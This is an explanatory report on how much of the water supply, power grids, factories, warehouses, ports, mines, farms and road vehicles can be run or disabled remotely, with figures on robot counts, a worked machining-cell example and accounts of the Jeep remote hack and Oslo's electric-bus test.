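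Suppose a water treatment works treats 100 litres a second and adds one milligram of chlorine per litre. It uses 8.6 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 70 litres of a common solution containing 125 grams per litre. A 2,000-litre tank would last four weeks. Operators can't extend that by much by changing the setpoint without weakening the disinfection, so a tanker driver has to come about once a month, connect a hose and fill the tank.

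The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve no more than 3,300 people. A small system might have one part-time operator, a well pump that a float switch turns on, and a dosing pump with a hand-set dial. Very little of this would respond to a remote command. But for a small town that wants remote control, a mobile modem and a vendor's app may be cheaper than a private network. Large utilities therefore tend to be at level 2, while small ones may be at levels 0 and 1 or at level 3. Censys found unprotected control screens, which suggests that some of the level 3 systems are poorly protected, and intruders have interfered with US water systems as well as Polish energy sites.

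Sensors can measure chlorine and cloudiness continuously, but testing for bacteria still requires a person to collect water in sterile bottles from taps around the network. A laboratory then generally incubates the samples for about a day. US rules require at least one routine sample a month for coliform bacteria from most of the smallest systems, and 480 from the largest. Without these samples, the pumps would keep running, but the utility would lose its main check that the water was free of sewage.

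Most valves on street water mains have no motor. When a main bursts, control room operators may see the pressure fall and stop a pump, but a crew has to find the leak, close the nearest valves with a long key, dig up the road and repair the pipe.

### Repairing lines and restarting a dead grid

Power lines also need work on site. A control room can disconnect a fallen line and often reroute power around it, but a crew has to raise the pole, join the wire and cut back the tree. Before touching anything, the crew checks on site that the line is dead, locks the switches open and earths the line. Crews take these steps even where every breaker has remote control, because a screen showing "open" is not reliable enough when an error could kill someone.

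Restarting a whole grid after a blackout, known as a black start, combines automatic control with a lot of human coordination. Most large power plants need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. A few can start without it, such as hydroelectric plants and gas turbines with a diesel generator. From there the steps are roughly as follows:

1. Staff start one of these plants and disconnect most customers from the lines around it.
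2. The control centre energises a line to a larger plant, so that it can start too.
3. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks. A block that is too large could pull the frequency down and stop the plants again.
4. Several of these small grids grow separately, and operators join them once their frequencies and voltages match.

Operators can do much of the switching remotely if communications still work. During a blackout, substations run their controls from batteries, often for about eight hours. After that, someone may have to bring a generator or operate the breakers on site. Governors matter even more than usual because one or two plants have to control the frequency alone. NERC advises that black-start plants must be able to control frequency autonomously.

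The power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in seconds at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. Operators used hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco to rebuild them. Spain's transmission network was back at about four the next morning, about 16 hours later.

| Function | Usual level | Acts without approval? | Remaining human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator governor | 1; none if purely mechanical | Yes | Maintenance and testing |
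| Automatic generation control | 2 | Yes, within a committed range | Manual control if it fails |
| Dispatch of power plants | 2 | No; a dispatcher chooses | At some plants, an operator carries out the instruction |
| Breakers in large substations | 2 | Only to clear faults or restore supply | Approval of planned switching; checks before repairs |
| Automatic reclosers | 1 or 2 | Yes | Line repair if the fault persists |
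| Small substations | 0 to 2 | Rarely | Driving out to switch by hand |
| Smart-meter disconnection | 2 or 3 | Depends on the utility's rules | Replacing faulty meters |
| Large solar plants | 2 or 3 | Often | Repairs |
| Rooftop solar and home batteries | Mostly 3 | Often | Repairs; reconnecting a device that has lost its link |
| Gas compressors | 2 | Partly; local controllers hold the setpoint | Maintenance; sometimes a restart on site |
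| Gas pipeline valves | 0 to 2 | Only automatic shut-off valves | Closing hand valves; relighting appliances |
| Pumps and dosing at large waterworks | 2 | Yes, between setpoint changes | Chemical delivery; sampling |
| Pumps and dosing at small waterworks | 0, 1 or 3 | Often | The same, plus setting some equipment by hand |
| Restarting a dead grid | 0 to 2 | No | Coordination between control rooms; switching where remote control has failed |

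## Factories and process plants

Oil and gas flow through a refinery much as water flows through a waterworks, so pumps can move them, valves can direct them, and a few people at screens can run most of the site. A car factory, by contrast, has to assemble thousands of separate solid parts, some of them soft or awkwardly shaped, and people still do much of the handling.

### Where the material flows

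A refinery unit that processes 100,000 barrels of crude oil a day takes in 184 litres a second. A furnace heats the oil to about 350°C and sends it into a tall column, where much of it rises as vapour. The column is hottest at the bottom, so heavier components condense low down and lighter ones higher up. Pipes at different heights draw off diesel, kerosene and naphtha.

A distributed control system (DCS) runs the column. It has many controllers around the plant, each with its own group of control loops, and shared screens in a control room. Engineers often stack the loops so that one controller adjusts the setpoint of another. If the top of the column gets too hot, the first controller raises the setpoint for the flow of cool liquid back into the top, and the second opens a valve until the flow matches. If pressure in the pipe carrying that liquid drops, the second controller corrects the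 flow within seconds, before the column warms noticeably. Many plants add a program that predicts how dozens of variables will affect each other and adjusts the controllers' setpoints every minute or so. An AI program has run a distillation column for weeks.

The people who remain mostly work outside the control room. They take samples, drain water from tanks, check pumps for leaks and odd noises, and turn the many hand valves that isolate equipment for repair. Restarting the plant after a major overhaul, which a refinery needs every few years, takes far more workers than normal operation.

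A highly automated plant can have very little remote control. The control room is usually on site, and if a refinery's link to head office can only send readings out, every valve there is at level 1. Some simpler plants are at level 2. Air Liquide, which separates air into oxygen and nitrogen, opened a centre near Lyon in 2017 from which operators run about 20 plants across France. Staff at the plants still handle maintenance and safety.

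People rarely touch the silicon discs, called wafers, that move through a chip plant. The wafers travel in sealed pods that hold up to 25 each. A carrier on a ceiling rail lowers a pod onto a machine, a small arm lifts each wafer inside, and the machine follows a recipe, which is a list of setpoints for temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. A wafer goes through hundreds of these steps over two or three months. This works because the industry agreed on standard sizes for wafers and pods, so the arm always picks up the same size of wafer from the same position. Technicians spend their time cleaning the machines' chambers and replacing worn parts.

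### Where people still fit the parts

Car factories combine highly automated work with largely manual work. In the body shop, robots make nearly all of the several thousand spot welds that hold a car body together. The steel panels are stiff, and clamps hold them in the same position every time. In final assembly, people install the seats, hoses, trim and wiring. The wiring is a heavy, floppy bundle of cables that may differ from one car to the next and lies slightly differently each time. A worker threads it through the body and can feel each connector click into place.

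Tesla tried to automate more of this work for its Model 3 and struggled to reach its production targets. One of its robots was meant to place fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs but often failed to pick them up. Tesla then found that the cars didn't need the mats and removed both the mats and the robot. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had automated too much. Robots have improved since then, but the low scores in *RoboDojo* suggest that soft parts and tight connectors would still cause them trouble.

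Electronics factories divide the work between machines and people in a similar way. Machines place components on circuit boards far faster than any person could, while people often connect the cables and close the case. Cameras can check that every component is there, but inspectors still look for scratches and uneven gaps, which are harder to define in software.

### Counting robots

Robot counts are the best-known statistics on factory automation. A record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11%, and 354,000 of them (59%) went to China. The United States came second with almost 38,500. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers in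 China installed 96,400, car makers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700.

The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. It represents robot makers among others, and its president is also an executive at one (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). That calls for some caution about the forecast, though less about the count of robots already sold.

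The federation estimates the 5 million by adding up 12 years of installations and assuming that every robot leaves service after 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). Only Japan reports its own total. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that robots last closer to 15 years, while some newer low-cost ones may last less than five. Changing the assumed lifespan doesn't affect the total much, because most of the robots are recent. With a ten-year lifespan, the federation's annual figures would add up to about 4.6 million.

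To compare countries of different sizes, the federation uses robot density, the number of robots divided by the number of people who work in manufacturing. The figures in the table are for 2025 and come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The last column converts them to employees per robot. South Korea, for example, has 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, or about nine employees per robot.

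| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| Sweden | 392 | 26 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World average | 152 | 66 |

The International Federation of Robotics offers robot density as "a measure for the degree of automation". South Korea has more than three times the robot density of the United States, but this does not mean that machines do three times as large a share of the work there.

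Robot statistics omit many computer-actuated machines. Müller defines an industrial robot as a manipulator that engineers can program in at least three axes, or directions of movement, which excludes valves, pumps and conveyors. A refinery could have software positioning thousands of valves and still have a robot density of zero. The statistics include the arms that handle wafers, but leave out several other machines that look like robots, such as purpose-built loaders for machine tools, circuit-board assembly machines and automated storage systems. By Müller's figures, the plastics and chemicals industry bought only 5% of new robots in 2024, including those that lift plastic parts out of moulds.

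Robot density also changes with the number of employees, even if the robots and their work stay the same. A factory with 100 workers and 10 robots has a density of 1,000 robots per 10,000 employees. If the owner installs a conveyor that replaces 50 of the workers, the density doubles to 2,000. If the owner instead hires 100 people to make a second product by hand, it falls to 500.

Revisions to the employment data can change the figures just as much. Müller gave the world average robot density for 2024 as 177, but in April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics gave it as 132, apparently because new official data showed far more manufacturing workers in China. In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, Demaitre (2026) reports that Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction as better data. South Korea's density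 also fell from 1,220 for 2024 to 1,066 for 2025, even though its factories installed another 30,000 robots. A change in how employees were counted seems a more likely cause than a mass scrapping of robots.

### One part through a machining cell

Cutting metal is among the most automated jobs in a factory, and it shows where the hand work goes when software takes over the main task. Suppose the maker of the village pump needs a batch of aluminium motor mounts. A cell for this might consist of a computer-controlled milling machine, a robot arm that loads it and a rack of 48 blocks, each 120 by 120 by 60 millimetres. (The quantities here are illustrative.)

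An engineer starts from a drawing and chooses the cutters, the order of the cuts and the places where clamps can grip. Software then calculates the path of each cutter. If the edge of a 12-millimetre cutter should pass through aluminium at 300 metres a minute, the cutter has to turn at:

300 ÷ (π × 0.012) ≈ 8,000 revolutions a minute

If a cutter turns 8,000 times a minute and each of its three teeth should shave off 0.05 millimetres per turn, it has to advance 3 × 0.05 × 8,000 = 1,200 millimetres a minute. The finished program is a long list of positions and speeds. The engineer usually tries it slowly on one block, with a hand near the stop button, because a wrong number can send the cutter into the clamp.

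| Step | During the run | Before or between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Software: the controller carries it out | Hand and software: an engineer prepares and tests it |
| Stock | Software: the robot lifts a block from the rack | Hand: someone saws the blocks and fills the rack |
| Clamping | Software: an air-powered vice closes | Hand: someone bolts in jaws that suit the part |
| Cutting | Software: motors move the cutter and the table | Hand: someone loads and measures the cutters |
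| Tool wear | Software: the machine counts cutting time and switches to a spare | Hand: someone replaces the worn cutters |
| Chip removal | Software: coolant and a conveyor carry chips to a bin | Hand: someone empties the bin and clears tangles |
| Inspection | Software: a probe measures the main holes | Hand: someone checks samples on a separate measuring machine |

The measuring machine is separate because a milling machine with a slightly bent axis will cut a hole in the wrong place, and a probe on the same axis may then measure the hole as correct.

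Every step in the middle column runs without a person, so the cell can run unattended until it runs out of blocks, chip space or usable cutters. At 15 minutes a part, the 48 blocks last 12 hours. Each block loses about 560 cubic centimetres of metal. Loose chips might take up ten times that volume, so a 600-litre bin fills after about 106 parts, or 27 hours. If the busiest cutter works six minutes on each part and wears out after ten hours of cutting, it and one spare would last 200 parts, or 50 hours. A second rack of blocks would extend the run to 24 hours, but a third would add very little without a bigger bin.

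Jams can end the run sooner. If one part in 500 causes a stoppage that needs a person, the chance of getting through 48 parts without such a stoppage is 0.998 to the power of 48, or 91%. Over a month of continuous work, which is 2,880 parts, the chance falls to 0.3%. A workshop can therefore leave such a cell running overnight fairly easily, but leaving it alone for a month would require far fewer stoppages per part.

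The mill is at level 1 of remote control if someone has to load the program at the machine, and at level 2 if the engineer can send and start it from another site over the company's network. In either case, a remote engineer can only cut the blocks in the rack with the cutters in the machine.

### Factories that run in the dark

Engineers call unattended production "lights-out" manufacturing because robots don't need ordinary lighting. The classic example is FANUC, a Japanese company that makes robots and the controllers for machine tools. At its plant near Mount Fuji in the early 1980s, about 20 people reportedly worked in the machining hall by day. At night the machines ran with only one person, in the control room. The day shift refilled the racks, as in the overnight run of the motor mounts, but on a much larger scale.

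About two decades later, FANUC said its robots could build other robots unsupervised for up to 30 days, at about 50 a day. A 30-day run would produce about 1,500 robots, each with its own castings, motors and cables. Unless an enormous automated warehouse stood next to the line, people must have kept bringing parts and taking the finished robots away. The claim is plausible for the line itself, but it comes from a company that sells this equipment, and it describes the longest run rather than the usual one. FANUC also had the unusual advantage of making large numbers of similar products, which it could design for easy assembly by its own robots.

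In 2012, Philips' shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, had 128 robot arms working three shifts a day, every day of the year. It also had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China that made shavers by hand. The factory often appears in lists of dark factories, sometimes with the claim that its only workers are nine quality inspectors. Those nine may have been the staff of one part of the factory.

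In these cases, whether a factory runs without workers also depends on which buildings count as part of it. A machining hall can run with nobody inside while people in the next building sharpen cutters, repair grippers and unload lorries.

### Why a new product needs more than new software

Someone with full remote control of a robot arm could move it in any way its joints allow, but getting it to make a different product would be much harder. A typical industrial robot repeats a taught motion. A technician guides the arm through a series of positions, the controller stores them, and the arm returns to each one within a fraction of a millimetre. The arm needs little intelligence to do useful work because everything around it is in a known place.

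The industry's own definitions reflect this limit. Müller calls a robot "reprogrammable" if its motions can change without physical alteration, and "multipurpose" if it can be adapted to a different application *with* physical alteration. The tool at the end of the arm does not count as part of the manipulator. The standard robot comes without one, and whoever installs it has to supply a tool for the job.

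Suppose the pump maker has a second cell, in which a robot picks up a square motor mount, sets it on a base and drives in four screws. The company now wants the cell to assemble a round float switch. An engineer could write the new motions in an office, but several pieces of hardware would have to change:

- The gripper has flat fingers that fit a square mount. A round plastic switch might slip out or crack.
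- The fixture, the cradle that holds the base still, has the wrong shape.
- The feeder is a vibrating bowl with a track that lines up one size of screw. Smaller screws could fall through it or arrive sideways.
- The safety cell, meaning the fence, gates and sensors that keep people away from the arm, suits the old reach and load. An engineer has to assess the new job and may have to move the fence.

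Someone also has to bring the new parts. All of this can take days or weeks, even if the new program takes an afternoon.

Factories can do some of this work in advance. An arm with an automatic tool changer can swap grippers by itself if someone has already put the right one in the rack. A camera that finds parts lying at odd angles may replace a special feeder. Many car factories build several models on one line, and software selects the right clamps and welding program for each body as it arrives. But engineers designed the lines for those models, and a body of a very different shape would need new clamps.

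Welding, painting and cutting robots are easier to redirect than assembly robots, because they can follow a new path with the same tool. Milling machines are even more flexible. One machine can cut thousands of different parts from the same kind of block. A machinist can also use it to cut new jaws for its own vice, but a person still has to remove the old jaws and bolt in the new ones.

A shortage of people who can do this work already limits how fast robots spread. Müller writes that only a rather small share of companies use robots, and that the engineering around the arm, such as vision and process design, often keeps smaller firms from adopting them. Specialist companies called system integrators do that engineering, and Müller says they are quite often the bottleneck. According to the International Federation of Robotics, easier programming and system integration are lowering the cost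 of installing robots, while advances in AI, machine vision and sensing let them do more. These changes help with motions and with finding parts, but a technician still has to build and fit most grippers and fixtures.

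## Warehouses, ports, mines and farms

A robot arm that assembles parts needs new grippers and fixtures when the product changes. Warehouses, ports and mines mostly avoid this problem because their machines move things in a standard form, such as a shelf unit, a shipping container or a truckload of ore.

The owner of a private site can also lay out the floor to suit the machines and keep other traffic off it. In Amazon's warehouses, storage robots work out their position from coded markers on the floor, and the company tightly restricts who can walk there, according to BTW Media. Vehicles on public roads took longer to automate in large part because they have to handle hazards that these robots do not, such as a child running into their path.

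### One book through a warehouse

When a paperback arrives at an Amazon warehouse with the company's newer robots, people usually unload the truck and open the cartons. Someone checks the book for damage and puts it on a conveyor that feeds three robot cells. In each cell, one machine turns the book the right way round and another pulls aside the elastic bands that keep things from falling off a fabric shelf. An arm then pushes the shelf's contents aside with a metal blade and slides the book into the gap. Few sites have all the machines described here.

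In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by these robots to store an item. The researchers work for Amazon, which developed the robots. The robots succeeded in 86% of attempts. In another 9% they failed to fit the item in but kept hold of it, so they could try again later. In almost 4%, something fell on the floor. The robots stored 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. At that speed a robot would drop something about ten times an hour, and someone would have to pick it up. People still did nearly all of this work, putting away more than 14 billion items a year, while the robots had put away about 500,000 in total.

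A storage robot 20 centimetres tall then drives under the shelf unit, lifts it and parks it among thousands of others. When a customer orders the book, a robot carries the shelf unit to a workstation, where a person finds the book, scans it and puts it in a plastic tote.

Amazon has also tested an arm called Vulcan at this step. In early 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 91%. But BTW Media points out that the station received 6,561 requests, and that for many of those Vulcan did not attempt, the software found no safe way to reach the item. Vulcan completed 71% of all requests. The rest went to people, which could mean the shelf unit had to cross the warehouse again.

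Conveyors take the tote to a packing station, where a person or a machine puts the book in a box or bag. Robots can handle the parcel more easily than the loose book. A robotic arm called Robin lifts parcels from a pile by suction and sets each one on a small mobile robot, which carries it to be sorted by destination. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tested a method of choosing picks on similar equipment. Over 2 million picks, the method reduced the share that missed from about 2.2% to 1.8%.

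Another robotic arm or a person loads the parcel into a cart. A mobile robot can take the cart to the loading dock, where people usually load the truck.

Amazon says robots play a part in 75% of its orders. That figure includes orders where a robot only fetched the shelf and people did everything else, so it doesn't measure how much of the work robots do. If the people at the workstations left, the robots could keep delivering shelves for a while, but no orders would reach the trucks.

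People also have to keep the floor clear. A fallen product or broken-down robot can block a busy route, and staff may have to stop robots across a much larger area before they can safely walk in. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon that looked for ways to spot these problems earlier.

Central software assigns tasks to the storage robots, but Amazon has not published which parts of the system depend on the cloud. The robots are at least at level 1 of remote control, and some could be at level 2 or 3. In June 2026 the company unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). This feature could make it easier for a worker to redirect the robot, but it is not evidence that anyone can redirect it from outside the building.

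### Robots and staff

Amazon had more than a million robots in October 2026, but only a few thousand were arms that handle products or parcels. Most of the rest carry things around. These figures come from an Amazon executive's interview with Ars Technica, as relayed by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). The company expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026.

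Amazon has more than 1 million robots, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). The article cites Amazon's 2025 annual report, which counts more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, including office staff. That is about two robots for every three employees.

GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon averaged about 670 employees per site in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years. Over a decade, annual packages shipped per employee rose from 175 to nearly 3,870. Robots probably explain only part of the 22-fold increase, because over the same period Amazon took over many deliveries that carriers such as UPS used to make.

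Robots also create work. Amazon says its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in maintenance and engineering roles, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Amazon has also dropped a robotic system soon after announcing it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced a system of several coordinated arms on Amazon's website in October 2025, and by the following February a note on the same page said that Amazon no longer used it.

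DHL's contract logistics division, which runs warehouses for other companies, has far fewer robots than Amazon. It reported more than 7,500 in May 2025 and had roughly 180,000 staff, or about 24 people per robot. One likely reason is that DHL's clients choose the products and may leave when a contract ends, which makes rebuilding a warehouse floor around robots riskier than it is for Amazon.

### Container ports

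Shipping containers are well suited to automation because they come in a few standard sizes and have the same fittings at each corner for cranes to grip. Even so, only 76 of the world's roughly 850 main container terminals had automated equipment in 2025, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. Those 76 make up 9% of the terminals but 15% of their land area, because automated terminals tend to be large. This inventory of automated terminals is probably incomplete.

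At 50 of the 76 terminals, automation covers only the cranes that stack containers in the storage yard. The other 26 also have driverless vehicles that move containers between the yard and the ship. Some of these 26 terminals also have remote-controlled or automated cranes at the waterside, and this most automated group has grown fastest since 2021.

China reports 30 automated container terminals and 30 automated terminals for other cargo, according to Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). If the Chinese and global counts use similar definitions, China has about two-fifths of the world's automated container terminals. Its transport ministry expects the country to have more than 90 automated terminals for all types of cargo by 2030.

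American ports have automated less than foreign ones. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ones in June 2023. It counted a port as having automated equipment if at least one of its terminals did.

| Equipment | US ports (of 10) | Foreign ports (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated or remotely operated yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
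| Driverless vehicles that carry containers | 1 | 7 |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 | 6 |
| Automated straddle carriers, which lift and carry containers | 1 | 0 |

Cost is one reason. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard 20-foot containers a year before automation might pay for itself, and most US ports handle fewer. Terminal operators also disagreed about whether automated equipment was faster. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023) found little evidence worldwide that large-scale automation had earned back its cost.

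A US dockworkers' contract reportedly allows some automated equipment only if paid jobs come with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*. A crane's level of automation therefore doesn't always show how many paid jobs come with it.

A remote crane driver sits in an office with joysticks and several camera views. Software can stack containers in the yard without help, but the remote driver often takes over for the last few inches when a crane lowers a container onto a truck, because the truck may have stopped slightly crooked and its driver may be standing nearby.

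This lets one person serve several yard cranes. If each crane loads 20 trucks an hour and each loading takes 30 seconds of remote driving, a crane needs ten minutes of driving per hour, so one driver could serve at most six cranes. The practical number would be lower because trucks tend to arrive in bunches. A remote ship-to-shore crane usually needs its own driver, because the ship moves and the crane handles one container after another.

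The cranes are typically at level 2. 中国网's *中国发布丨我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026) reports that staff at some Chinese terminals control equipment from more than 30 kilometres away over a fibre network.

Dockworkers called lashers still do most of the fastening and releasing of containers. Steel rods hold many of the containers on a ship's deck in place, and lashers have to remove the rods before a crane can lift those containers. Containers on deck also have twist locks between their corners, which workers on the quay or on a platform on the crane usually remove by hand. After loading, the lashers do the same work in reverse. A few terminals, including one in Qingdao, have used robots for twist locks, but handling the long rods in the cramped spaces on deck is harder to automate. Containers below deck mostly sit in vertical guides and need no rods, but cranes can't reach much of the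 hold until the containers on the deck above it have been released and removed.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Open-pit mines have their own roads, and their haul trucks repeat the same trips thousands of times. A driverless truck uses satellite positioning to follow a mapped route, and it stops if its sensors detect something in the way or if it loses its radio link. Other vehicles in the area carry transmitters so the traffic software can track them.

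GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may have drivers, so the number running without drivers is lower.

Nearly all the recent growth has been in China, which had 562 of these trucks in July 2024 and 2,090 a year later, according to Mining Technology. The rest of the world had about 1,840 in July 2026, not many more than the nearly 1,600 worldwide that S&P Global (2023) reported for May 2023, most of them in Australia.

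Driverless machines are still a small minority in mining. GlobalData estimates that 4.2% of mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous or ready to be, according to Mining Technology. The share is well over 10% for haul trucks in Australia. The 1,000th very large autonomous truck from the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu started work in Nevada in 2026 and can carry 290 tonnes, according to Pitts.

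Controllers watch the trucks from an office at the mine or in a distant city, usually over the company's own network (level 2). Companies seldom publish how many trucks each controller supervises. In many mines a person still operates the excavator that fills the trucks, so a line of driverless trucks may have to wait if that person stops work. Crews also refuel the trucks, change their tyres, and clear fallen rocks from the road, because a truck can detect a rock and stop but can't move it.

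### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto has also automated the trains that carry ore from mine to port in Western Australia. Its driverless trains have been in full operation since 2019, on a private railway that now has almost 2,000 kilometres of track. A typical train is about 2.4 kilometres long and carries around 28,000 tonnes of ore. The round trip averages about 800 kilometres and takes some 40 hours, including loading and unloading.

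An onboard computer controls each train's speed and brakes, while controllers set routes and watch the trains from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Several hundred people there also oversee the company's mines, processing plants and ports in the region. The railway is at level 2. Before automation, the company had to take replacement drivers across the desert by road to meet trains part-way, so automation saved time as well as wages.

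The railway still needs people to maintain the track, repair wagons and recover trains that break down. In May 2024 one of its driverless trains hit disabled wagons and derailed. Crews had to clear the wreckage before traffic could resume.

A 2018 accident on a neighbouring railway shows that damaging infrastructure remotely can take much less work than repairing it. A driver for the mining company BHP got out to inspect a wagon, and the train, which was not a driverless model, rolled away with nobody on board. It travelled 92 kilometres before controllers in Perth deliberately derailed it with one remote command that switched the points. Repairing the line took more than a hundred workers about a week.

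### Farms

A farmer has less control over a field than Amazon has over a warehouse floor, because rain turns soil to mud, stones come to the surface, and deer may be lying in the crop.

The most common form of automation is therefore limited to steering. A guided tractor uses satellite positioning, with corrections from a ground station, to follow planned lines to within a few centimetres. The farmer usually stays in the cab to watch the machinery behind, clear blockages and refill the seed. By 2019 US farmers used guidance on more than half the land planted with several major crops, including maize and soybeans. In a 2023 survey, however, only 27% of US farms used any precision agriculture technology. As with office buildings, larger farms adopt it first.

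Guidance alone puts the steering at level 1, because the computer is on the tractor and the farmer starts it there. Some newer tractors can work with nobody in the cab. The farmer takes the tractor to the field, attaches the equipment and then starts it from a phone, which puts it at level 3. One person could supervise several of these machines, but each would stop when it ran out of seed or fuel, or met an obstacle it couldn't identify.

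Many tractors and harvesters also have a mobile connection that reports their location and condition to the manufacturer or dealer. In some cases, the connection can also be used to lock the machine. In spring 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. The thieves sent some of them more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, but when they tried to use the harvesters, they found that they had been locked remotely.

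The account came from an unnamed Ukrainian business contact, so the details are uncertain, including who sent the command. If it is accurate, the machines were at level 3 and the command worked across an international border during a war. The dealer could track the harvesters but could not drive them back. The contact also said the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

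## Road vehicles, trains and drones

The harvesters from Melitopol could be locked remotely but not driven remotely, and road vehicles also vary in what they allow. Some only receive software updates from their maker, others can also be disabled or slowed remotely, and a few drive themselves or take driving commands from elsewhere. Hundreds of millions of vehicles have the connection needed for updates, and at least several million can be disabled remotely. Those that use public roads with nobody at the wheel probably number in the tens of thousands.

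### Updates over the air

An over-the-air update is software that a vehicle downloads through a mobile network or Wi-Fi, usually while parked. A computer in the car checks that the update comes from the maker, stores it, and installs it on one or more of the car's controllers. A modern car has dozens of controllers, including those for the brakes, the battery and the touchscreen.

In many cars, software updates change only the maps and the screen, but in some they can change nearly everything. When Consumer Reports tested Tesla's Model 3 in 2018, the car needed 152 feet (46 metres) to stop from 60 miles an hour. Tesla then updated the braking software remotely, and the distance fell to 133 feet (41 metres).

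Analysts count connected cars more often than updatable ones. According to I-Connect007, the research firm Berg Insight put the number of cars with an active built-in connection at 338 million at the end of 2025 and found that 83% of new cars had such a connection. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* gives a higher figure for a year earlier, 362 million, or 20.5% of all cars on the road. That figure may include cars whose connection is no longer active. By either count, about a fifth of the world's cars are connected.

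Cars that can update almost all their software are much rarer. Most are battery-electric models from companies that make only electric cars, according to the International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles*. Many other makers have moved some functions onto shared computers but keep separate controllers for safety-critical systems.

### Disabling a vehicle from a distance

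General Motors' OnStar service can slow some stolen cars at the request of police and stop them from restarting. The thief can still steer and brake. OnStar had more than 11 million subscribers in late 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), though not every car or subscription includes this function. Some American lenders fit a device that prevents a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million cars had one. Nobody publishes a world total for either kind of device.

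Two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed in July 2015 that outsiders could remotely control parts of a Jeep Cherokee. A Wired journalist drove it on a highway in St Louis while the researchers sat in a house about 16 kilometres away. They changed the ventilation, radio and wipers, then disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only in reverse at low speed, so they could not have driven the Jeep to a chosen destination.

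Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It could not send the software fix over the air, so it mailed USB sticks to owners or had dealers install it. Meanwhile, the mobile carrier blocked the remote connection.

### The Norwegian bus test

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested what manufacturers could do remotely to their electric buses. It took two buses into a disused mine, where it could cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese maker, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL, a Dutch maker.

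The Chinese bus, unlike the Dutch one, could receive updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that the bus's maker, Yutong, could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, according to Ruter's statement in Fortune (2025), and the cameras had no internet connection. Ruter reported no case of anyone shutting down a bus this way.

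Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), the company said its communication unit has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said updates need the bus operator's approval and change only comfort functions, screens and diagnostics.

The two accounts partly concern different equipment. A bus that loses power will stop even if its steering and brakes are completely isolated. But the accounts conflict over whether the connection reaches anything that matters for driving. Ruter had physical access to the bus, so its account of the connection probably deserves more weight, though its conclusion that Yutong could stop the bus is still an inference.

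Operator approval is also a limited check. Breivik and Tjomsland point out in *Et SIM-kort fra eller til løser ikke sikkerhetsutfordringen* (2026) that makers encrypt their updates, so an operator cannot see what it is approving. They say the same problem affects connected vehicles from every country, whether electric or diesel. Tjomsland worked on the test project.

Ruter considered the Yutong bus easy to isolate because only one route connects its critical functions to the outside world. It also said it would delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates first. According to Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, Yutong said that an operator could simply remove the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that the test never demonstrated this, and that a vehicle may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a satellite receiver or a SIM built into a chip. They expected further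 tests in autumn 2026.

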